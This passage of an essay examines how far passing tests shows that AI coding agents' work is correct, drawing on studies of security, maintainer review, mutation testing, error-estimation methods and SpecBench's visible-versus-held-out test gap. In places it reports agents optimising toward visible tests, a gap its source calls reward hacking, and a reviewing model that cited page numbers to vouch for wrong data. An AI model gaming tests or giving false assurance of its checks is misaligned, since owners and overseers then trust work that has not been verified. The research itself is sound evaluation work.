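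These rates would be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because every task comes from a place where a real program had a vulnerability. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports a similar result for an older model on its benchmark, *SusVibes*, which also uses tasks with a known security risk. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet solved 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives. It tested its work thoroughly, but only for the properties in the task description. It wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a fault with corrupt archives. The service then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make it create Java objects of the uploader's choosing, which an attacker can exploit.

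The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure. The defense is often a local check, such as confirming that an index lies within an array, and careful programmers include it without being asked. The agents did worst on withholding information from people who shouldn't see it, at under 1%. That defense depends on a policy about who may see what, which the description didn't contain. The reminder barely helped here.

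An agent's own tests may miss flaws even in a defense it has tried to add. *DualGauge* (2025) audited failed attempts by coding agents and found that a partial defense could pass the agent's scripts but fail the benchmark's security tests. Since the agent saw only its own passes, it had no reason to revise the code.

### Code that no test needs

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied changes that may have side effects. They collected 6,728 successful solutions by 18 models to tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. They undid each block of changed code separately, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

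On average, 11% of the code blocks in a solution were unneeded by this standard. When the researchers probed these blocks with other inputs, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error it would not otherwise have raised. Some of these blocks may be useful work rather than side effects. But the benchmark's tests pass with or without them, so a pass is almost no evidence that they are right.

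Human developers left slightly more unneeded code, about 14%, so agents were no worse by this measure. Agents did 4.5 percentage points worse when the researchers also used the developers' solutions to judge which behavior was needed, but that standard favors the developers.

### What maintainers think of code that passed

Open-source projects usually accept a change only after a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, reviews it. Maintainers consider many properties that tests don't check.

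In a 2025 study, METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent's solutions passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not seen, 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready for the project to accept. They estimated that the four passing solutions would need an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do a whole task.

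In a larger study by METR (2026), four actual maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%.

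After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap looks even larger when expressed as the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated this length at about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, though these estimates are rougher.

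Not every rejection came from an unexamined property. Some maintainers objected to poor style or damage elsewhere in the program, but others found that the change didn't fix the original problem, a failure the tests were supposed to detect. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The models it tested are now old.

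Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tested newer models against maintainers' standards. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write its 150 tasks and specified which faults would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the change.

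When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, the website LLM Reference listed a score of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100-task set in version 1.1. The comparison is inexact because the versions differ, but newer models do seem to meet these standards more often. The scores combine correctness with everything else, so they don't show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from properties that ordinary tests don't check.

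*FrontierCode* also runs an agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail. The same procedure would have caught the tests that were written for faster software but passed on the old, slow code.

### When easy properties predict hard ones

Good qualities often go together, so the 40 passes may be some evidence about properties that no check examines. If a restaurant's dining room is spotless, its kitchen is probably clean too, because the same careful manager runs both. But the dining room becomes a poor guide to the kitchen once the manager knows that inspectors never look anywhere else.

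Passing checks is reasonable evidence about unchecked properties when the checks did not shape the work. A programmer who writes the JOIN code without seeing the tests and then passes them all is probably competent, and may well have handled invalid input too. An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may succeed without that general competence. Training can have the same effect. METR suggests that models trained on automatically graded tasks may become better at those tasks than at work that is hard to grade.

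Goel and colleagues' results give the defense little support. Across their 18 models, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks a model solved was almost unrelated to the share of its code that was needed (correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, the share of needed code tended to be lower for models that solved more tasks (−0.59).

Those correlations compare different models, but the owner wants to know what a pass means for one agent. METR's 2025 study offers a small comparison of this kind, because its researchers recorded flaws in solutions that failed the tests as well as in those that passed:

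| Flaw | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

As expected, solutions that passed the tests were more likely to have a working main function, but they were about as likely as failing solutions to have the other flaws. Only four solutions passed, so each one changes the rate of a flaw among them by 25 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a moderate relation between passing and the other flaws.

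METR's later study doesn't show whether passing the automatic tests predicts other properties, such as how well a change is written. Its maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and they approved a failed change for only one of 27 issues. Passing may predict approval only because maintainers reject changes that don't work, however well written they are. To measure how passing relates to the other properties, reviewers have to rate each property separately.

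In a better study, experts would rate the security, documentation and other unexamined properties of several hundred solutions by one agent, including failures, without knowing the test results. Comparing the solutions that passed with those that failed would give the likelihood ratio of a pass for each property. The experts would need to treat unfinished work carefully because, as Wu and colleagues note, a program that does nothing passes every security test.

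The researchers could also show the agent the tests for a random half of the tasks. If passing predicted security only when the tests were hidden, that would be good evidence that working toward the tests had weakened the relation between passing and security.

For a program that has already passed its tests, the owner mainly needs the second factor in the chain rule, the probability that a program is secure given that it passed. An expert could estimate this by reviewing a random sample of similar programs that the agent wrote and that passed their tests. If 15 out of 20 were secure, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%.

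## Coverage and mutation testing as measures of what checks would catch

Even a check that examines the right property can miss an error in it. In the running example, the JOIN test passes 20% of wrong code, but that rate is invented, and a real owner would need a way to estimate it. Programmers commonly judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and by mutation score, the share of deliberately planted errors that the tests detect.

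### Running code without checking it

Suppose the company gives free delivery on orders of $100 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. The agent writes this function:

```
def delivery_charge(total):
    charge = 5
    if total > 100:
        charge = 0
    return charge
```

The third line contains a fault. It should say ">= 100", because an order of exactly $100 qualifies for free delivery.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. A single call with a $150 order runs every line here, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts both outcomes of every decision. The $150 call covers only the outcome where the total is above 100, so branch coverage stays at 50% until a second call with, say, a $50 order covers the other.

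A test that makes both calls and ignores the results has 100% coverage of either kind and detects nothing. Unless the function crashed, the test would pass even if every customer paid a million dollars. Adding expected answers makes it a real test, but it can still miss the fault. All four tests in this table have full coverage:

| Orders in the test | Expected charges | Triggers the fault | Detects the fault |
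|---|---|---|---|
| $150, $50 | none | No | No |
| $150, $50 | $0, $5 | No | No |
| $150, $50, $100 | $0, $5, $5 | Yes | No |
| $150, $50, $100 | $0, $5, $0 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns follow the definitions of Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's. It detects the fault if its oracle also rejects that output. So

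detection rate = share of faults triggered × share of triggered faults that the oracle rejects

Coverage concerns only the first factor. A test can't trigger a fault in code it never runs, so low coverage is a reliable warning. High coverage is much weaker evidence, because running a faulty line often produces the right output anyway. Coverage also doesn't measure missing code. If the agent had forgotten the free-delivery rule, the function would have no branches, so one call would cover all of it.

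The second factor depends on the oracle, and a good one can be hard to build. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, note that recognizing a crash is trivial, but the easiest way to tell whether a file system works properly is to compare it with another that does.

Coding agents often leave out the oracle, the part of a test that checks the result. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) searched 86,156 sets of test-file changes by five agents for patterns that indicate a check, such as a comparison with an expected value. In 80.2% of them, the added code had no check or only a weak one, such as confirming that a result exists. That figure probably overstates the problem, since an agent that adds a few lines to an existing test file may rely on checks already there. In newly created files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for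 OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

The agents in the study date from December 2024 to July 2025, so current ones may do better. The search also classified a file as weak if it only asserts that something is true or false, which can be a good check of a function that returns true or false.

### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing measures both factors together. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as altering a number or reversing a condition, and runs the tests on the changed version. If a test that passed before now fails, the tests have detected the change. The tool then restores the program and makes a different change. Each changed version is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

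Here are five mutants of the delivery function, with the results for the test that expects $0 for a $150 order and $5 for a $50 order:

| Original code | Mutant | Orders with a different charge | Does the test notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| charge = 5 | charge = 6 | All up to $100 | Yes |
| total > 100 | total >= 100 | Exactly $100 | No |
| total > 100 | total < 100 | All except $100 | Yes |
| charge = 0 | charge = 1 | All above $100 | Yes |
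| return charge | return 0 | All up to $100 | Yes |

The score is four out of five, or 80%. The test that ignores the results has the same coverage but scores zero.

The one mutant that the tests miss is the correct program. A programmer who asks why no test distinguishes ">" from ">=" would have to look up what should happen at exactly $100, and would find the fault. So the list of missed mutants can be more useful than the score.

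Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. Programmers call these equivalent mutants, and the score should leave them out. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is at least 10 behaves identically, so no test can detect it. No automatic method can identify all equivalent mutants, so someone has to inspect by hand the mutants that the tests missed, or make an assumption about them.

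*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes coverage as a weak proxy for finding faults and mutation testing as a stronger criterion. But mutation testing relies on the assumption that tests that catch planted errors also catch real ones. Groce and colleagues describe the two ideas behind this assumption. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults resemble small changes. The coupling effect is the idea that tests that catch simple changes usually catch complicated combinations of them too. Groce and colleagues don't find the evidence for either idea fully convincing.

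The assumption is especially doubtful when an agent has misread its instructions. It may write flawless code for the wrong task, in which case no small change to the code resembles the actual mistake.

If the same language model writes both the tests and the mutants, it may miss the same possibilities in both. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) therefore generates mutants with a rule-based tool, which keeps them independent of the models under test.

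### From a mutation score to confidence in a step

If planted errors are a fair sample of real ones, the mutation score estimates the detection rate, and one minus the score estimates the false-pass rate in Bayes' rule for a pass. Suppose a tool plants 60 changes in the JOIN code. Ten are equivalent to the original code, and the JOIN test detects 40 of the other 50. The score is 80%, so the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, as in the running example, and confidence in a passed step is again 98.9%.

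With 50 mutants, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 66% to 90% if the mutants were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the test tends to catch or miss mutants of the same few lines together. The mutation score also doesn't show how often the test fails correct code, so the owner would have to measure that separately.

A bigger risk is that the agent's real errors are harder to notice than the planted ones. The table shows how this would affect the owner's confidence, assuming that errors in different steps are independent:

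| Share of real errors that each test catches | Confidence in one passed step | Confidence in all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, equal to the mutation score | 98.9% | 65% |
| 60% | 97.9% | 43% |
| 40% | 96.9% | 28% |
| 20% | 95.9% | 19% |

The difference looks negligible for one step because the agent is right 95% of the time anyway, but over 40 steps it can change a program from probably right to probably wrong.

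### Coverage and the size of a test suite

Many teams require a minimum level of coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether suites with higher coverage detect more errors. They drew random sets of tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. For each program they drew 1,000 sets of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of 30 and so on, 31,000 sets in total. They then measured each set's coverage and counted the mutants it detected.

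They summarized the results with Kendall's τ, a correlation that compares the test sets two at a time. It is 1 if the set with higher coverage always scores better and −1 if it always scores worse. A value near zero means that coverage doesn't predict which set is better. These are the figures for statement coverage when sets of all sizes are compared with each other:

| Program | Correlation with share of all mutants noticed | Correlation with share noticed in the code the tests ran |
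|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The middle column is high partly because a test set that runs more code has more mutants it could detect. The last column removes this advantage by measuring how thoroughly the tests check the code they run. In HSQLDB, a database system, sets with higher coverage ran much more code but detected a smaller share of the mutants in it.

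Larger test sets have higher coverage and also detect more mutants, so size alone could produce these correlations. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, every correlation fell, to about zero for Joda Time. For Apache POI, the correlation with all mutants fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. In general, the correlations with all mutants became moderate, and those with mutants in the executed code became low.

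Stricter kinds of coverage gave almost the same results as statement coverage, including one that closely resembles the criterion US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find code that needs more tests, but that a coverage target is unlikely to produce effective tests.

The study used mutants in place of real faults and counted every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent to the original program. For Apache POI, this was 35% of all mutants. Groce and colleagues add that tools spread mutants evenly through a program, but nobody knows whether real faults are spread that way. Coverage might therefore predict real faults less well than it predicts mutants.

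### The objections to fixing suite size

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Reid Holmes himself, criticize the method of fixing suite size. Developers write tests to exercise some behavior, and the number of tests is a by-product, so a random draw of 100 tests doesn't resemble any suite a developer would write.

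Comparing only suites of equal size may also hide a real effect of coverage. If a developer adds tests to raise coverage, the larger suite is part of how coverage improves detection. Similarly, a study that compared only students who had learned the same amount could miss the effect of studying longer on grades.

Their statistical objection applies mainly to a 2018 study by Mike Papadakis and colleagues, which used the same method with real faults. The ordinary correlation between a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite detects a particular fault, and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8. The limit drops to 0.58 when 90% of the suites detect the fault. In one case, 23 of a project's 6,068 tests detected the fault. A random tenth of the tests contains at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of no more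 than 0.56, which a researcher could easily mistake for a moderate relationship.

Chen and colleagues instead propose picking tests at random, keeping only those that increase coverage, and comparing the result with a purely random set of the same size. They repeated this 100 times for each of 231 real faults in Java programs. The sets chosen for coverage detected more faults than the random sets. Once coverage could rise no further, adding tests that detected additional mutants gave the best results.

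So coverage is a reasonable guide for choosing tests, even if it ranks random test sets of the same size poorly. Neither result gives the owner a detection rate, because coverage could rank two suites perfectly even if one caught only 10% of errors and the other only 20%.

Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether a mutant resembles a particular real fault. They calculate what share of the tests that detect the mutant also detect the fault. An owner with a record of the agent's past mistakes could use this measure to find out which planted errors resemble those mistakes.

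### When the code may already be wrong

All of these studies used tests from human developers. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analysis with tests written by 11 language models. Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote tests separately for the buggy and corrected versions of 318 Java methods with known bugs, which produced 101,123 tests in total. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected code and failed on the buggy code.

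When the models had seen the corrected code, branch coverage and mutation score were both good indicators of which settings detected more bugs. Across the 13 settings, each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected, compared with 0.62 for statement coverage. Suites with more tests weren't clearly better, so size doesn't explain these results.

Within any single model, however, all the correlations were weak. Average coverage could help someone choose between two models, but the owner has one agent and wants to know which of its 40 tests to trust. Higher coverage on step 17 than on step 30 is little reason to trust step 17 more.

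When the models were given the buggy code, coverage hardly predicted detection, even across models. In one of the study's examples, a Java method should report whether two pieces of text are the same, but the buggy version reports a difference when the program stores the same text in two different ways. A model given the correct method wrote a test that expected a match, but when given the buggy method, it wrote a test with the same input that expected a difference. The second test runs the faulty code, so it counts toward coverage, but it passes because it expects the wrong result that the bug produces.

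Zhao, Zhou and Cohen did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy code, because mutation testing requires every test to pass on the original program. A test that exposes the bug fails on that code, so the tester would have to remove it first.

For the delivery function, the test with orders of $150 and $50 scored 80%. A correct test for a $100 order expects no charge, so it fails on the agent's code and is excluded. An incorrect test that expects a $5 charge passes, and it also detects the ">=" mutant, which charges nothing for that order. The score rises to 100%, but the tests would now fail if someone corrected the fault.

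When an agent tests code it has just written, usually nobody has established that the code is right, and the owner wants the tests to do that. The study of coding before testing found that models that have seen their own faulty code tend to accept its output. A high mutation score on such code shows that the tests would detect a change in its behavior, whether or not its current behavior is right.

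That is still useful for catching damage from later changes. In a long task, step 30 may break code that was right after step 3, and tests with a high mutation score would probably catch the error. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen likewise find the measures informative for regression testing, which looks for such damage. To learn whether step 3 was right in the first place, the owner needs expected answers from another source, such as the specification or the accountant.

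### Hard faults in code written by models

Hamidi and colleagues studied cases in which language models write both the code and the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to Python tasks, some from deliberately ambiguous or incomplete descriptions. The researchers compared each solution's output with a reference solution's and found 73,785 faulty programs.

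They then discarded 43,272 of these as too easy, because at least a quarter of the available tests triggered the fault. They kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066. For every fault, they built test suites by adding randomly chosen tests as long as each one raised statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score. They repeated this 100 times for each measure.

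| Measure used to choose tests | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

With all three measures, the tests detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The choice of measure made little difference, and no measure was best on all four sets of tasks. When the researchers limited the number of tests someone would have to read, choosing tests by any of these measures was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

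Better inputs alone would not solve this problem. The tests already triggered about a third of the faults, but they rejected the wrong output in only about one in twenty of those cases because the expected answers were wrong or missing.

The researchers then hid the code and asked the models for new expected answers, giving them only the triggering inputs and the task description. For suites chosen by mutation score, this raised detection by an average of about 6.6 percentage points, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. They report no change for suites chosen by coverage, which is odd because better expected answers should help both kinds of suite.

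These rates don't describe ordinary faults in model-written code, because the researchers removed more than half of the faulty programs before the experiment for failing too many tests. Before any selection, the median fault would have changed the output in about a third of the available tests. Ten tests chosen at random would trigger such a fault about 98% of the time, though a model had written some of the available tests specifically to expose faults.

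Hard faults still matter to the owner because testing removes mostly easy ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the faults in an agent's work are easy and its tests catch 85% of them, while the other 10% are hard and the tests catch 2%. The tests then catch 77% of all faults. But 42% of the faults that remain in passed work are hard, up from 10%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce their number.

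### Planting errors in other kinds of work

Many of an agent's intermediate results are not programs. The agent may summarize customer complaints or convert old records into a new format, and a person or another model then reviews the result. The owner can test such a reviewer the same way, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

Suppose the agent has converted 500 customer records. Someone makes a copy, changes 20 entries to wrong values, writes down which ones, and gives the copy to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds 16 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. If the reviewer also finds eight errors that nobody planted, these are probably about 80% of the real ones. That suggests there are about ten real errors and the reviewer missed about two.

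The person planting the errors must check that each one is really wrong and that the reviewer has the information needed to notice it. The reviewer shouldn't know how many errors there are or where they are. Planting them in a copy keeps them out of the finished work, and the untouched entries show how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. For example, Alharbi changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one part of a paper and left the correct figure in the results. Two language models then reviewed the papers and found 12.1% of the errors under ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and claims. Both are older open-weight models, so these rates probably understate what the best current models would find.

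The type of error made a great difference. With text-only papers and ordinary instructions, the models found these shares:

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend, such as "improves" changed to "degrades" | 0% | 0% |

An overall detection rate therefore depends on which errors someone chose to plant. Pixtral-Large would have looked like a fairly good reviewer if Alharbi had planted only invalid statistical claims, and useless if the only planted errors had been reversed trends. The planted errors should include the kinds the agent makes, in similar proportions, and the owner should look at the rate for each kind separately.

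A reviewer can also miss errors while appearing to check carefully. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information taken from ten documents and asked a model to check it against the originals. The model noticed one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells made wrong by swapping two columns and some of the rows. It cited page numbers as evidence that those 40 cells were right. An owner who saw those citations would trust the table more without good reason.

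### Estimating the errors that remain

Comparing two reviewers' findings can help estimate how many errors remain, even if nobody has planted any. The method comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and releases them. If half of the next catch carries marks, the biologist had probably marked about half of the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software reviews to 1992.

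The calculation needs the number of errors that only one reviewer found, the number that only the other found, and the number that both found. Suppose, in an invented example, that Ana finds 20 errors in the agent's work, Ben finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. Ben found 12 of Ana's 20 errors, or 60%. If the two work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, Ben probably found about 60% of all the errors too. Since Ben found 15, there are about 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. In general,

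estimated total = (found by Ana × found by Ben) / found by both

Together they found 23 different errors, so about two remain. If the overlap had been only three, the estimated total would have been 100, with 68 errors still undiscovered.

With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction, the usual remedy, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It can mislead when one reviewer found nothing. In *Context Engineering* (2026), an AI system noticed none of its own errors while building something, and a reviewer later found 12. Chapman's formula gives (1 × 13) / 1 − 1 = 12, which would mean that no errors remain. But because the builder found no errors, its findings can't show how many the reviewer missed.

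A more common problem is that reviewers find the same errors because those errors are easy. The invented checks from earlier catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If there are 50 errors of each kind, two such checks each find 50 errors, including 41 found by both. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. Since the checks found 59 different errors, the owner would conclude that two remain, when the true number is 41.

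The large overlap makes both checks look thorough, but they agree mainly because they catch the same easy errors. The estimate is too low whenever one check is more likely to find an error that the other has found. It also leaves out errors that neither check could find, such as a misreading built into both.

If two checks complement each other, they catch more errors together than independent checks would, but the estimate is too high. Suppose one check is good at finding obvious errors and the other is equally good at finding subtle ones. Each still finds 50, but they have only nine in common, so the formula gives 278 errors instead of 100.

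In practice, capture-recapture tends to underestimate the faults that remain. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that this happens because software reviews don't fully meet the method's assumptions. Estimates based on language models reviewing each other's work are likely to be too low for the same reason, since the models share many of their errors.

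More reviewers improve the estimate if the calculation allows some errors to be harder to find than others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends such a model, with a method called the jackknife. The simplest jackknife takes the number of different errors found and adds a fraction of those that only one reviewer found. With *k* reviewers, the fraction is (*k* − 1) / *k*. Four checks like the ones above would find about 67 of the 100 errors, 15 of them only once, so the estimate is 67 + 0.75 × 15, or about 78. That is better than 61 but still too low. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum number of reviewers for suitable estimates.

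Planted errors can show how far the estimate is off, because their true number is known. Suppose the owner plants 20 errors, each of two reviewers finds 12, and both find the same 11. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 11, or about 13, instead of 20. The owner could then multiply the estimate for the real errors by 20 / 13, or about 1.5. Wohlin and colleagues similarly use a correction factor based on experience. The correction works only if the proportion of subtle errors is roughly the same among the planted errors as among the real ones. If all the planted errors are easy to find, both reviewers will find nearly all of them, and the correction will be close to 1 however many subtle errors remain.

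## Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the agent stores prices in cents in step 9, then writes invoice code in step 22 that treats prices as dollars. The test for step 9 saves a price of $4.50 and confirms that the database holds 450. The test for step 22 supplies a made-up price of 4.50 and confirms that the invoice shows $4.50. Both tests pass, but the finished program reads the stored 450 as dollars and bills the customer $450.

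The specification allows either unit, so neither step is wrong by itself, and the error is the mismatch between them. The owner's fifth premise, that correct parts make a correct whole, can therefore be false even when the other four are true.

### Properties that belong to no single step

These invented examples from the company's program show four common kinds of misfit:

| Property | One part | Another part | Result |
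|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state | Order entry keeps its own copy of the stock figures | Returns processing updates the original | The program refuses orders for goods that are back in stock |
| Units and formats | The import code writes 3 April as 03/04 | The report code reads the month first | An April order appears in March |
| Assumptions | A search returns orders in whatever sequence is fastest | The "latest order" screen shows the last one in the list | The customer sees the wrong order |
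| Total resource use | Calculating one customer's balance takes 0.2 seconds | The monthly report needs 9,000 balances | The report takes half an hour |

A test of one part usually misses such faults because the person writing the test makes up the data that the other part would supply. If that person misunderstands the data, the test will contain the same mistake.

The number of combinations that could fail grows faster than the number of steps. A run of *n* steps contains *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so 40 steps form 780 pairs and 80 steps form 3,160. Doubling the steps doubles the local checks but roughly quadruples the pairs. Some faults appear only when three steps combine, and 40 steps form 9,880 groups of three.

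Most pairs of parts in a real program never interact. As an invented example, suppose a program has 40 parts, and each interacting pair has a 99% chance of fitting together, independently of the others. If each part passes its result only to the next one, 39 pairs interact, and the chance that they all fit is 68%. If one pair in ten interacts, the chance falls to 46%. If all 780 pairs interact, the chance is 0.04%. This is one reason programmers try to keep the connections between parts few and simple.

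Operating systems have many such connections. In *OSFoundry*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how redesigning the part of Linux that limits how much memory and processor time a group of programs can use also required changes to memory allocation, scheduling, disk access and networking. They warn that an agent's code for one part can look right and compile, but fail when the whole system starts up.

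### Testing single features and their combinations

*SpecBench* measures how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues assembled 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine the same features. The specification states that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes all the tests, visible and held-out.

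The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. If a program passes all its visible tests and 60% of its held-out tests, the gap is 40 percentage points.

The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total. Codex used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode used six other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Every model had near-perfect visible scores, but the held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three search methods that managed its attempts.

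Models with better scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. No one could have told the stronger models from the weaker ones by the visible scores alone. Longer searches didn't close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured size by the length of the reference program. They found that the 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines.

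However, size is only a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). Some of the extreme gaps on large tasks, such as the lookup-table compiler's, also have nothing to do with combining features.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections inside a program multiply faster than the tests of its features. In *SpecBench*, the short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines and the long ones 54 for 45,600 lines, so a long program has about a ninth as many tests per line. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from thinner testing of individual features.

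### A database with a separate handler for each feature

One agent's database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of its held-out tests. The program had a separate piece of code, called a handler, for each of SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING (which keeps only the groups that meet a condition).

A query that lists the departments with more than ten employees joins the employees table to the departments table, groups the rows by department name and keeps the groups with more than ten rows. The JOIN handler combines the tables correctly, but the GROUP BY handler can't find columns that a JOIN brought in, such as the department name. GROUP BY worked in the visible tests, which used it only on a single table.

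The program lacked a shared record of which columns exist at each stage of a query, which table each came from, and what other names the query gives them. No single feature needs that record, so testing each feature alone could not show that it was missing.

In the programs Zhao and colleagues inspected, much more of the gap came from failures to combine features and failures on unusual inputs than from deliberate exploits.

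### Showing the agent the combination tests

If the agent ignores combinations of features because no visible test requires them, adding visible tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests that combine several features, then added others about as difficult as the held-out tests. The held-out tests stayed unchanged and hidden.

On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On several other tasks it barely changed, and on the C compiler task it rose by 25 points. The researchers attribute the rise to conflicting demands, since the parts of a compiler depend so heavily on each other that a change that satisfies one new test can break something else.

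The database result suggests that the agent could make the features work together but had no reason to, while the compiler result suggests that it couldn't even when it had a reason. The owner can't tell in advance which problem applies, so the held-out tests are still necessary even after the agent has seen tests of combinations.

### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking, but much of it may come from lack of skill. They say the database program was not a deliberate exploit, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if skill were the problem. The distinction doesn't change how far the owner should trust the visible passes, but it does affect the remedy. Tests the agent can't tamper with would address cheating, but if the agent can't design a large program, it needs a better model or a simpler design.

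The held-out tests are also harder because a test that uses several features fails if any one of them is faulty, even if they fit together perfectly. If each feature handled 95% of uses correctly and the faults were independent, only 86% of three-feature tests would pass. A third set of tests, hidden but limited to single features, would measure this effect, but *SpecBench* has only two sets.

This probably can't explain the database program. Each feature would have to fail in about 30% of its uses for only 35% of three-feature tests to pass. The researchers also read the code and found the missing record, which is better evidence than the scores.

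In the C compiler task, the compiler Claude built showed that the held-out tests with invalid programs check a different property. These tests make up about a fifth of the total, so they alone could produce a gap of about 20 points.

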